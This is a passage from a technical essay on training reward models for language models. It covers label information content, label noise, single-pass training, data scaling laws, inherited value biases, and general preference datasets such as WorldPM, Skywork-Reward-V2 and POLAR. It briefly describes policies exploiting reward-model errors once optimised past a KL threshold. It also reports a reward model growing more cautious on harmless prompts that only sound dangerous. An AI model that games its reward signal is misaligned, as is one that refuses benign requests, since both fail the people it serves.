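The h's are the numbers in the network's internal state, and training chooses only the weights w. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a layer of this kind for images and text. According to the paper, the network limits what the layer can learn, and the comparisons set the direction of the reward. The comparisons don't need human labels, because a real web caption counts as the better description of an image and an altered version as the worse one. The paper cites a text reward model by Fan and colleagues that learned in a similar way, from real continuations of web texts paired with continuations of other texts.

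Researchers also use these layers as linear probes, to test what a network already represents. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained probes on several families of language models. The probes picked the preferred answer 75–80% of the time on Nectar, a public preference dataset, but only 58–62% of the time on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. In most cases, accuracy changed by less than 3% when the network had already been through preference training. So most of what the probes could use was already in the network before preference training.

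The paper attributes the low figure on Anthropic's data to noise, since human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time there. But a model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree. If each annotator makes the majority's choice 75% of the time, two of them agree about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625), and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 75% of the time. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 scored 72.0% on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. That model was larger and had far more training data, so the comparison is rough, but a weighted sum of frozen features probably misses some information that training the whole network can capture.

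*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) supports this. On the same Anthropic data, a linear probe of a 2.6-billion-parameter model was right 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network was right 64.9% of the time. An earlier version reported 95.2%, but the corrected version withdraws that figure.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that every language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model, which can be calculated from the model's output scores. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts, which is not true of much of the web. A reward calculated this way would presumably favour text that is typical of the pretraining corpus. In the tests by Clymer and colleagues, a similar preference for predictable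 text failed whenever the right answer was unusual, so comparisons are still needed to correct the reward.

Training different starting models on the same comparisons shows how much earlier training contributes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same small dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. The starting models' scores on many general benchmarks also correlated with the quality of the resulting reward models, at 0.8 or more.

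Supervised fine-tuning contributes too. Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward models that started from the plain pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with ones that started from a version fine-tuned on demonstrations:

| RewardBench category | Pretrained only | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Difficult chat | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Safety | 64.7% | 84.9% |
| Reasoning | 79.1% | 85.8% |
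| Overall | 72.9% | 84.2% |

The pretrained model needed only a few thousand comparisons to tell good chat answers from bad ones. For safety and difficult chat, the same comparisons worked much better when the model had been fine-tuned first. A team that looks only at the size of the preference dataset will therefore underestimate how much data went into the reward model.

In some subjects, the base model matters more than the preference data. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at maths, beat reward models ten times their size on maths. Neither of the two preference datasets it compared, Skywork and Tulu, had a clear advantage in that subject. The choice of data mattered more in other areas. Skywork helped most with safety and keeping to the topic, Tulu helped most with factual accuracy, and combining them worked best on average.

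### At most one bit per comparison

A label that marks the better of two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in one fair coin flip. It carries less if the labeller is unreliable. If a label is right 75% of the time, it carries about 0.19 bits:

1 + 0.75 · log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19

The 1.4 million labels that Meta collected for Llama 2 therefore contain at most 1.4 million bits, or about 177 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. The answers contain far more information, but the loss uses them only to predict the labels. The labels alone hold too little information to teach a network Python or pharmacology.

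Choosing among existing features takes much less information. Suppose the network has 1,000 features and people's preferences depend on one of them. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so ten perfectly chosen and perfectly reliable labels could be enough, or a little over 50 labels that carry 0.19 bits each. Real training needs many more because preferences depend on several features at once and nobody picks the pairs to be as informative as possible. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) also assumes that few features matter. It adds a penalty that pushes the other weights towards zero and reports that this helps reward models built on small language models.

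Each label also carries too little information to record why the labeller preferred an answer. A labeller who prefers an answer because it is accurate and one who prefers it because it is long give the same label. If the accurate answers in a dataset are nearly always the longer ones, another 100,000 pairs of the same kind won't show which quality people cared about. Telling the two apart requires pairs in which the accurate answer is the shorter one, and some kinds of prompt produce such pairs more often than others.

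### Wrong labels mostly weaken the signal

Reward models can learn from labels that are often wrong, as long as the mistakes are random. Suppose people truly prefer an answer with probability q, and a careless process then flips a share f of the labels. The answer now wins with probability

f + (1 − 2f) · q

If 30% of labels flip, an answer that should win 90% of the time wins 66% of the time, and one that should win 10% of the time wins 34%. The better answer still wins more often, so with enough data a reward model will rank the two correctly. But the difference between their win rates shrinks to 40% of its former size. The number of labels needed to measure a difference equally well grows with the inverse square of its size, so it takes about 1/0.4² ≈ 6 times as many labels.

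In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on them, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept at least 90% of their accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. The worst result was 78.9%, for a Llama 2 model on Anthropic's data.

These percentages make the results look better than they are, because guessing is right 50% of the time. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy, but its advantage over guessing drops from 20 points to 13.

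Shen and colleagues also found that flipped labels push the reward model's predictions towards 50%, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback, this reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, but it also shrinks the differences between scores. With the same KL penalty, smaller differences move the policy less, so a team with noisy labels may need to lower β to move the policy as far.

Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones. If tired labellers tend to pick the longer answer, their errors all favour length, and more data strengthens that bias in the reward model.

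### Why training usually stops after one pass

The loss on a comparison keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, reaching zero only at an infinite gap. A network with billions of weights can get close to zero by memorising the winner of every pair, including mislabelled ones. Every pair is new during the first pass, so the network can lower the loss on it only by learning something it has in common with earlier pairs, whereas on a second pass the network can lower the loss from memory.

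InstructGPT's reward model got visibly worse on held-out comparisons when Ouyang and colleagues trained it for more than one pass over the data, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on the second pass over the same data. Cohere instead trained its reward model in two stages, first with one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples that several reward models had relabelled, then on about 350,000 high-quality samples.

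*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why stopping early works. It proves that, in a simplified setting where all answers start with equal scores, one training step moves each answer's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. An answer that won its only comparison moves up by one unit, and an answer that won 70 of its 100 comparisons moves up by 40. Training to completion would push the score of the answer with one win up without limit, because it has never lost. This matters a lot in practice because most answers in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison.

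The rule has exceptions. Eight of the 18 best reward models trained for *RewardBench 2* had made two passes over their data, and this didn't generally make the resulting policies worse. How soon memorisation becomes harmful probably depends on the learning rate, the size of the dataset and how many of the network's weights can change. Even where extra passes are harmless, more comparisons help more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that four passes over a dataset produced no better results than one, while one pass over four times as much data did substantially better.

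### Early measurements of dataset size

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 therefore multiplied the labelling cost by eight but added only a little over three points of accuracy.

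Shen and colleagues found that the gain from more data depends on the dataset. Between 10% and 25% of Anthropic's comparisons were enough to reach 95% of the full set's accuracy, but the safety dataset SafeRLHF needed at least half. Larger models gained less from each doubling of the data, which fits the idea that they start with better features. On RewardBench, more data from the same source often didn't help and sometimes hurt, while 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF worked better than 140,000 from Anthropic's set. The advantage was clearest on the safety questions, so this is evidence that relevant data helps, not that small datasets are enough in general.

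Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show how good a policy's answers will be after training, so Gao and colleagues measured the quality of those answers directly. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a strong reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the resulting answers with the gold model.

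As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed

gold reward = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β isn't the penalty coefficient in the training objective). Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond that the policy is mainly exploiting the reward model's errors. More comparisons led to higher gold reward and less exploitation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on dataset size.

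They also found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models didn't need much less data to pass this threshold, although the paper mentions that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI. The threshold is unlikely to hold for current models, which start with much better features.

### A law for the number of comparisons

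*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula, first in theory and then in experiments, for how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. The policy has a KL budget K, which limits how far it may move from its starting point.

Their theory simplifies the problem a great deal. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these answers suitable, each with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of answers to compare without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up. The starting policy picks among suitable answers without knowing their rewards, and the improved policy can use the comparisons. For every such policy, the average gain in reward is at most

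σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where log is the natural logarithm. The minimum means that the policy can run out of either budget or data.

The proof handles the two limits separately. For the KL budget, a standard inequality from information theory shows that a policy within K of the starting policy can gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

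The proof bounds the gain from the data by counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so picking an answer outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and no policy can do better than picking the best of those. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The policy can also fall back on an answer with no expected gain, which changes 2pM to 1 + 2pM and gives the second half of the bound.

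The logarithm appears because the best of a larger group is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. On average, the best of ten draws is 1.54σ above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51σ above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24σ above it. Each tenfold increase takes ten times as many additional draws as the previous one and improves the average best draw by less.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers once gives a complete ranking, and the policy then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt, within the KL budget. The gain has the same form as the bound, but with √M in place of M inside the logarithm. Since log √M is half of log M, the two differ by a factor of at most about √2 when both the budget and the dataset are large. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, because each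 answer's win rate still gives nearly the right ranking.

The KL budget should therefore grow in line with log(pM), which adds about 0.69 units of KL each time the data doubles. A policy that stays below this budget misses possible gains, while exceeding it risks exploiting the reward model.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 English prompts from Arena 140K, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and split these into 300 pairs per prompt. They labelled all 300,000 pairs with a gold reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and came from NVIDIA's Nemotron series. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, making one pass over the data each time.

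To test the reward models, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For each reward model they recorded the highest gold reward that any N achieved. They then fitted the results for different dataset sizes with a straight line in √log M, log M, √M or M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the fits explained these shares of the variation (R²):

| Gain grows in line with | R² |
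|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't distinguish √log M from log M at this size. For the two larger reward models, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. With noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better (0.954 against 0.951).

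For most decisions, it hardly matters whether the gain from more data follows √log M or log M. Increasing the data another thousandfold, from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million, would add about 85% of the gain from the earlier 500-fold increase (from 600 to 300,000) under √log M, and about 111% under log M. Either way, a team that wants a noticeable improvement from more data of the same kind has to multiply its dataset rather than add a few thousand comparisons.

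The theory fits surprisingly well given how little it resembles a reward model. In the theory, comparing two answers gives no information about a third that differs by a single word, whereas real reward models depend entirely on such generalisation. The gold rewards weren't bell-shaped either, as the distributions for all four prompts the researchers examined had a longer tail of bad answers. The law may hold for a more general reason than the one in the proof, and until someone finds that reason, extrapolating far beyond 300,000 comparisons is risky.

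The experiment was also easy for the reward models. One gold model supplied all the labels, so the models had a single consistent standard to learn. Testing the law with human preferences remains future work. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, and the same language model wrote the answers to both, so training matched use almost perfectly.

The number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000. Some of the gain credited to more comparisons in the law could come from more varied prompts. A team can't use the law to choose between 300 comparisons on one prompt and one comparison on each of 300 prompts, because M is the same in both cases.

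### Relevance and size in the same formula

In the bound, p and M appear only as a product, so a dataset with a tenth of the relevance needs ten times the comparisons. If the KL budget isn't the limit, the maximum gains are:

| Comparisons (M) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.87σ | 1.97σ |
| 30,000 | 3.58σ | 2.87σ |
| 300,000 | 4.17σ | 3.58σ |
| 3,000,000 | 4.69σ | 4.17σ |

With 300,000 comparisons, reducing p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the maximum gain from about 4.17σ to 3.58σ, or 14%. Collecting 3 million comparisons instead of 300,000 would exactly offset this loss. With 3,000 comparisons, the same reduction in p lowers the maximum gain by 31%. So by this formula, a poor match hurts teams with little data the most and has fairly little effect on a team that already has a huge general dataset.

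Treating p in the formula as the relevance of a dataset to the use case is an interpretation. It is a reasonable one, because comparisons on recipes involve few answers that would suit a question about contract law. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure of how much the suitable answers to different prompts overlap. They say it isn't central to their analysis, and they never varied it in the experiments. Nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset, so the table illustrates a trade-off, but a team can't use it to decide how many comparisons to buy.

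The formula probably also understates the harm from a bad match. In the theory, an answer has the same reward for every prompt that it suits, so irrelevant comparisons are useless at worst, but in practice they can be misleading. If a reward model learns from chat data to prefer long explanations and applies that preference to bug fixes, ten times as much chat data would only strengthen the preference. More data can compensate for irrelevant comparisons, but not for comparisons that reward the wrong thing in the use case.

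### Biases that comparisons leave in place

A reward model that relies mostly on pretraining also keeps the preferences it learned there, except where the comparisons override them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward models score single words as answers. The words came from lists that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships (such as "love" and "family").

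Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed, as expected, when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among the ten highest-scoring words for the positive questions, the Gemma reward models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama ones averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The pretrained models' word probabilities showed the same pattern before any fine-tuning.

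The public reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings for both. On about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, stabilised about a third of the way through and never closed. On a second collection, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap shrank as the data grew, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it.

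Other cases were less favourable. A reward model built on Qwen, a third model family, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap from Llama didn't close after 100,000 comparisons. Reward models from another group still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000. Those models were trained with a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its biases.

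One-word answers to big questions are a narrow test, and the trained models were small. The study also compares reward models with each other and not with human answers, so the gap doesn't show which family is closer to what people want. But few comparisons in a general dataset depend on whether freedom matters more than love, so it isn't surprising that the ranking from pretraining persists.

This makes small preference datasets riskier for some uses than for others. An assistant that advises people on whether to leave a job or move closer to their parents will often face a choice between agency and communion, while one that fixes spreadsheets rarely will. A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons could tilt that advice in a direction no labeller chose. Correcting the bias would probably take far fewer than 100,000 labels if the comparisons used prompts of this kind, because each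 label would bear on it directly, but Christian and colleagues tested only general datasets.

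## Can a very large general dataset replace use-case prompts?

A very large general dataset can replace many of the use-case comparisons a team would otherwise have to collect, but probably not all. It helps most with judgments of correctness and relevance, which are much the same in every use case. The evidence is weaker and mixed on whether it helps a reward model learn what a particular group of users likes.

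### Forum votes first, human labels second

Preference pretraining means training a reward model on a huge general set of comparisons and then fine-tuning it on a smaller, specific one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried this early on in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, building the general set from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where people had already left signals about quality.

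Training on general data first made the later training on specific comparisons more efficient, with gains at both 500 and 5,000 specific comparisons. The same general data also helped with several different fine-tuning datasets. In the general stage, simple better-or-worse labels worked better than finer rankings.

But the test examples came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples, and few human comparisons were available in 2021. The experiments showed that general comparisons can reduce the number of specific ones a team needs. They didn't show how well the reward models would do on new kinds of prompt, or whether the general stage would still help a team with 100,000 labels of its own.

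### The forum mattered more than the topic

Wang and colleagues studied these questions with WorldPM, a series of reward models trained on about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange. Before choosing that source, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums. They also trained models on separate parts of Stack Exchange. The table gives accuracy in percent on five general tests. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and its labels come mainly from GPT-4.

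| Training data | PPE Human | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all boards | 62.8 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 |
| Programming board only | 63.3 | 83.3 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 63.0 |
| All other boards | 62.7 | 85.7 | 72.3 | 76.2 | 62.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 |

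A reward model trained only on mathematics questions predicted Chatbot Arena users' votes as well as one trained on every board. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences don't depend on the domain.

The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Changing the topic within Stack Exchange moved the scores by less than three points, but changing the forum moved them by up to 17. Stack Exchange boards share rules, moderators' habits and a culture of voting for answers that solve the problem, so the standard for a good answer stays roughly the same when the topic changes. The experiment is good evidence that the topic matters little in that situation, but it doesn't cover fiction or companionship, where the standard is different.

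Matching prompts to the use case may also help. Training on the mathematics and programming boards gave a score about 2.5 points higher than training on the full mixture on RM-Bench, where half the categories are maths and code.

### What 15 million comparisons improved

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the full dataset and tracked their loss on 12 test sets.

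Performance on adversarial tests improved steadily with more training data at every model size. In these tests, the worse answer is well written but contains a planted error, misses part of the question or goes off topic. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same percentage.

Results on objective tests, where coding, maths, science and instruction-following questions have known right answers, depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all. This fits the idea that training on comparisons mostly selects among features the model learned in pretraining. If a small model can't represent whether a graduate-level physics answer is right, millions more forum votes won't help it judge that answer.

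Scores on subjective tests didn't improve with more data at any model size. The labels for these tests came from Chatbot Arena voters, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4.

Safety results were mixed. The models learned to recognise answers to harmful requests, but late in training they got worse on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models became more cautious about questions such as those on weapons in a video game, because some of the answers might also apply to real weapons. A games company and a school would probably disagree about which of these answers are acceptable, and a reward model can't learn from forum votes which standard to apply.

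### Length, formatting and taste

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the flat subjective results. Longer answers tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, and early in training the reward model relied on length even more than the voters did. When voters preferred the longer answer, the model picked the same one 82% of the time almost from the start, and this rate stayed about level with more data. When they preferred the shorter answer, the model matched them only 57% of the time at first, but this rate rose slowly as the model came to rely less on length. On a test whose labels favor longer answers, that change would lower measured accuracy.

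To separate style from content, the researchers fitted each test's labels with

P(first answer preferred) = σ(a · D + b · Z)

Here D is the difference between the reward model's two scores, and Z measures differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. If the labels partly reward length, the fitted b accounts for that, and only the rest is attributed to D. With this correction, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels but fell just short of it on GPT-4's. More training data still didn't help. The correction barely changed the HelpSteer2 results, which had been just as flat. Length and formatting therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Wang and colleagues mention emotional and cultural preferences among the factors they didn't control.

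Some of the labels are also wrong. In one Arena prompt, a user asked whether a + c must divide b + d if a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred an answer with a false proof to one with a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13). WorldPM scored the answer with the counterexample higher.

How long to train a reward model on general data depends on whether its users prefer brief or detailed answers. In a best-of-256 experiment, WorldPM selected shorter answers as its training went on. Scores on Arena Hard, where the judging instructions call for concise answers, kept improving until about 10 million comparisons. On Alpaca Eval, which calls only for the best answer from a human perspective and tends to favour long ones, the largest model did best after 0.6 million.

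### How many specific comparisons does it save?

Wang and colleagues next fine-tuned reward models on three specific datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from the ordinary language model. A language model of the same size as the reward models then wrote 64 answers to each Arena Hard prompt, and each reward model picked the best one.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, without WorldPM | 7B, with WorldPM | 72B, without WorldPM | 72B, with WorldPM |
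|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 65.9 | 70.3 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 90.4 | 90.8 |

For the smaller model, WorldPM plus 7,000 comparisons (70.3) beat 100,000 comparisons without WorldPM (67.9), but not 800,000 (72.4). The same reward models rank in the same order by accuracy on Arena votes. So the 15 million forum comparisons helped more than 93,000 extra comparisons of the more usual kind, but less than 793,000. This estimate is rough, because the three datasets also differ in quality and in how well they suit Arena Hard.

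The specific data was still useful after training on the general data. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised the smaller model's score by 4.3 points with WorldPM and 6.5 points without it.

The benefits varied by subject. For the 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, WorldPM raised accuracy on RM-Bench's coding pairs from 60.8% to 69.3%, but accuracy on Arena votes only from 64.8% to 66.7%. The large model's safety scores rose on some tests and fell on others. Much of the overall gain came from the first 5 million forum comparisons. Beyond that, the objective scores rose most consistently and the subjective ones fluctuated.

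Alibaba also tried WorldPM in its own reinforcement learning. It trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preferences, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a policy. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based reward model scored higher on all five in-house tests, including code (64.5 against 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 against 73.5). The writing gain is surprising, given the flat results on subjective tests. Perhaps the general stage made it easier to learn taste from the in-house labels, even if it didn't teach taste itself.

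### Twelve million comparisons that added nothing

The votes behind WorldPM come from one family of forums, but most general preference data mixes many sources with different standards, and adding more of it can be useless. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models released in July 2025, Liu and colleagues started with a seed model trained on about 80,000 comparisons. When they added 12 million uncurated comparisons from public datasets, the new reward model was no better than the seed. The √log M law would predict a gain from 150 times as much data, but it assumes that the labels all follow one underlying standard.

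Curation changed this. In its first stage, Liu and colleagues repeated the following steps eight times:

1. Language models describe each comparison: the type of task, how objective and how controversial it is, and what a good answer to this prompt would need.
2. Annotators check some of the comparisons, using search engines, code execution and language models. These become the gold set.
3. The team trains a reward model on machine-labelled comparisons and tests it on the gold set.
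4. For each gold comparison, a search program finds similar ones in the unchecked pool. It retrieves eight if the reward model got the gold comparison wrong. If the model was right, it retrieves fewer, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
5. Language models label the retrieved comparisons after seeing similar ones with human labels.

The second stage extends this to tens of millions of comparisons without further human work. It decides which comparisons to keep using the filter described earlier and another reward model, which is trained only on human-checked labels.

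With curated data, scores rose steadily as the dataset grew. In an early version with 16 million comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 of them (1.8%) outscored the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Labelling any 290,000 comparisons wouldn't give the same result, because the selection and labelling drew on a much larger pool. Still, the result shows that size isn't always what makes a huge dataset effective.

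The final models trained on 26 million curated comparisons:

| Reward model | PPE Human | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best (INF-ORM, 70B) | 64.2 | 64.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |

### What the human checks contributed

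Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a single round of curation. Having language models check the labels on their own raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it 2.3 points above the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised it 0.9 points above plain machine labelling, so it is a cheap partial substitute for human checking.

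Human labels helped most when annotators had the means to find out which answer was right. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the seed model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators also had the machine-written descriptions, and to 74.2 when they followed the full protocol, which included search and other tools.

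Those tools are less useful for questions of taste. The annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide. About three quarters of the data is objective by the language models' estimate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences.

### How general is a general dataset?

Skywork-Reward-V2 improved a lot at predicting Arena votes, where WorldPM had stalled. Better labels are one possible reason. Another is that the Skywork data consists mostly of chatbot answers to the kinds of prompts people give chatbots, so it resembles Arena traffic far more than forum posts do. In that case, matching the use case would explain part of the improvement. The team removed comparisons that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, but the general resemblance remains.

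A dataset this large may also already contain the use case. According to the labels from the first stage, creative writing makes up 4.1% of the data and role play 0.37%. If the 26 million curated comparisons have the same mix, they include about 1.1 million on creative writing and 96,000 on role play, each more than in all of HelpSteer3-Preference. But more than 95% of the comparisons are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese, which leaves little for all other languages together.

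Large mixtures also contain opposing standards. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on Stack Exchange comparisons where an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. The new model picked the answer Arena users preferred about 38% of the time. Random label errors would have led to about 50%, so the disagreements are systematic, and reversing the labels would give about 62%. Liu and colleagues reversed labels in their discarded data, and adding the reversed comparisons raised their Llama model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6.

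Wang and colleagues instead argue against filtering out such comparisons, because they record what real people preferred. Benchmark scores can't settle this, since the benchmarks apply their own standard. If a product's users agree with the discarded votes, reversing those votes would make the reward model worse for that product.

### POLAR: pretraining without preference labels

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no preference labels in the general stage. Its method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model.

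For each prompt x, usually the opening of a text from a pretraining corpus, one language model writes two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and a different model writes a third, b. The reward model receives the prompt, a₁ as a reference and one of the others as a candidate. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

This has the same form as the usual loss, except that the "preferred" answer is the one from the same source as the reference. Nobody has to judge quality, so computing power is the main limit on the amount of data.

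The justification starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(best policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y) + f(x)

where f(x) depends only on the prompt. The reward therefore measures how the desired policy differs from the starting one. A model that can tell how close an answer is to the desired policy's answers should be able to steer training towards them. This is a motivation more than a proof, because the formula needs exact probabilities and POLAR sees one sample answer from each policy.

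Human annotators then rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

The general stage for the 7-billion-parameter version used 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 language models and training checkpoints. That is about 90% of the roughly 4 trillion tokens used to pretrain the underlying language model, compared with 0.17% for WorldPM. The general stage took about 160,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning took about eight.

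### What POLAR still needs labels for

Recognising sources is not enough to judge answers. Dou and colleagues gave the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR the best answer to each prompt in RMB and asked it to choose the better of the next two. Before fine-tuning, it was right 66.3% of the time, about the same as a simple measure of textual similarity to the best answer (65.5%). Fine-tuning on the 150,000 ranked examples raised its accuracy to 74.0%. The gain was especially large in creative writing, from 64.5% to 85.5%.

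The general stage proved more valuable in reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 56.5 |
| 7B, ranked examples only, no reference answers | 59.7 |
| 7B, ranked examples with reference answers | 60.8 |
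| POLAR 7B (general stage, then ranked examples with references) | 63.2 |
| WorldPM 72B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 60.5 |

The general stage added 2.4 points, and the references added about one. Even without the general stage, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well as WorldPM, which is ten times its size. The smaller model's ranked examples may have suited the task well, since their prompts came mainly from the same public datasets as the reinforcement learning prompts. The Skywork models that Dou and colleagues tested were an older generation trained on 80,000 comparisons, so POLAR's lead over them is not evidence about Skywork-Reward-V2.

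POLAR replaces some of the labeling work with writing reference answers. Every prompt in reinforcement learning needs one, and Dou and colleagues had leading language models write 1.25 million. The policy scored 56.4 after supervised fine-tuning on these answers, so the improvement didn't come just from access to good answers.

The scores depend on the reference's wording as well as its content. In one example, the prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer, three. A reworded correct sentence scores −1.3, a correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.5, and a wrong answer scores −9.5. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the longer one scores closer to the wrong answer than to the short correct one. This could be an advantage for a developer with clear local standards. A clinic, for example,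 could write references in the cautious style it wants, and the reward model would give higher scores to answers like them. But someone at the clinic would have to know what a good answer looks like for each kind of prompt, which is much of the work that general data was supposed to save.

### Broad judgment and local standards

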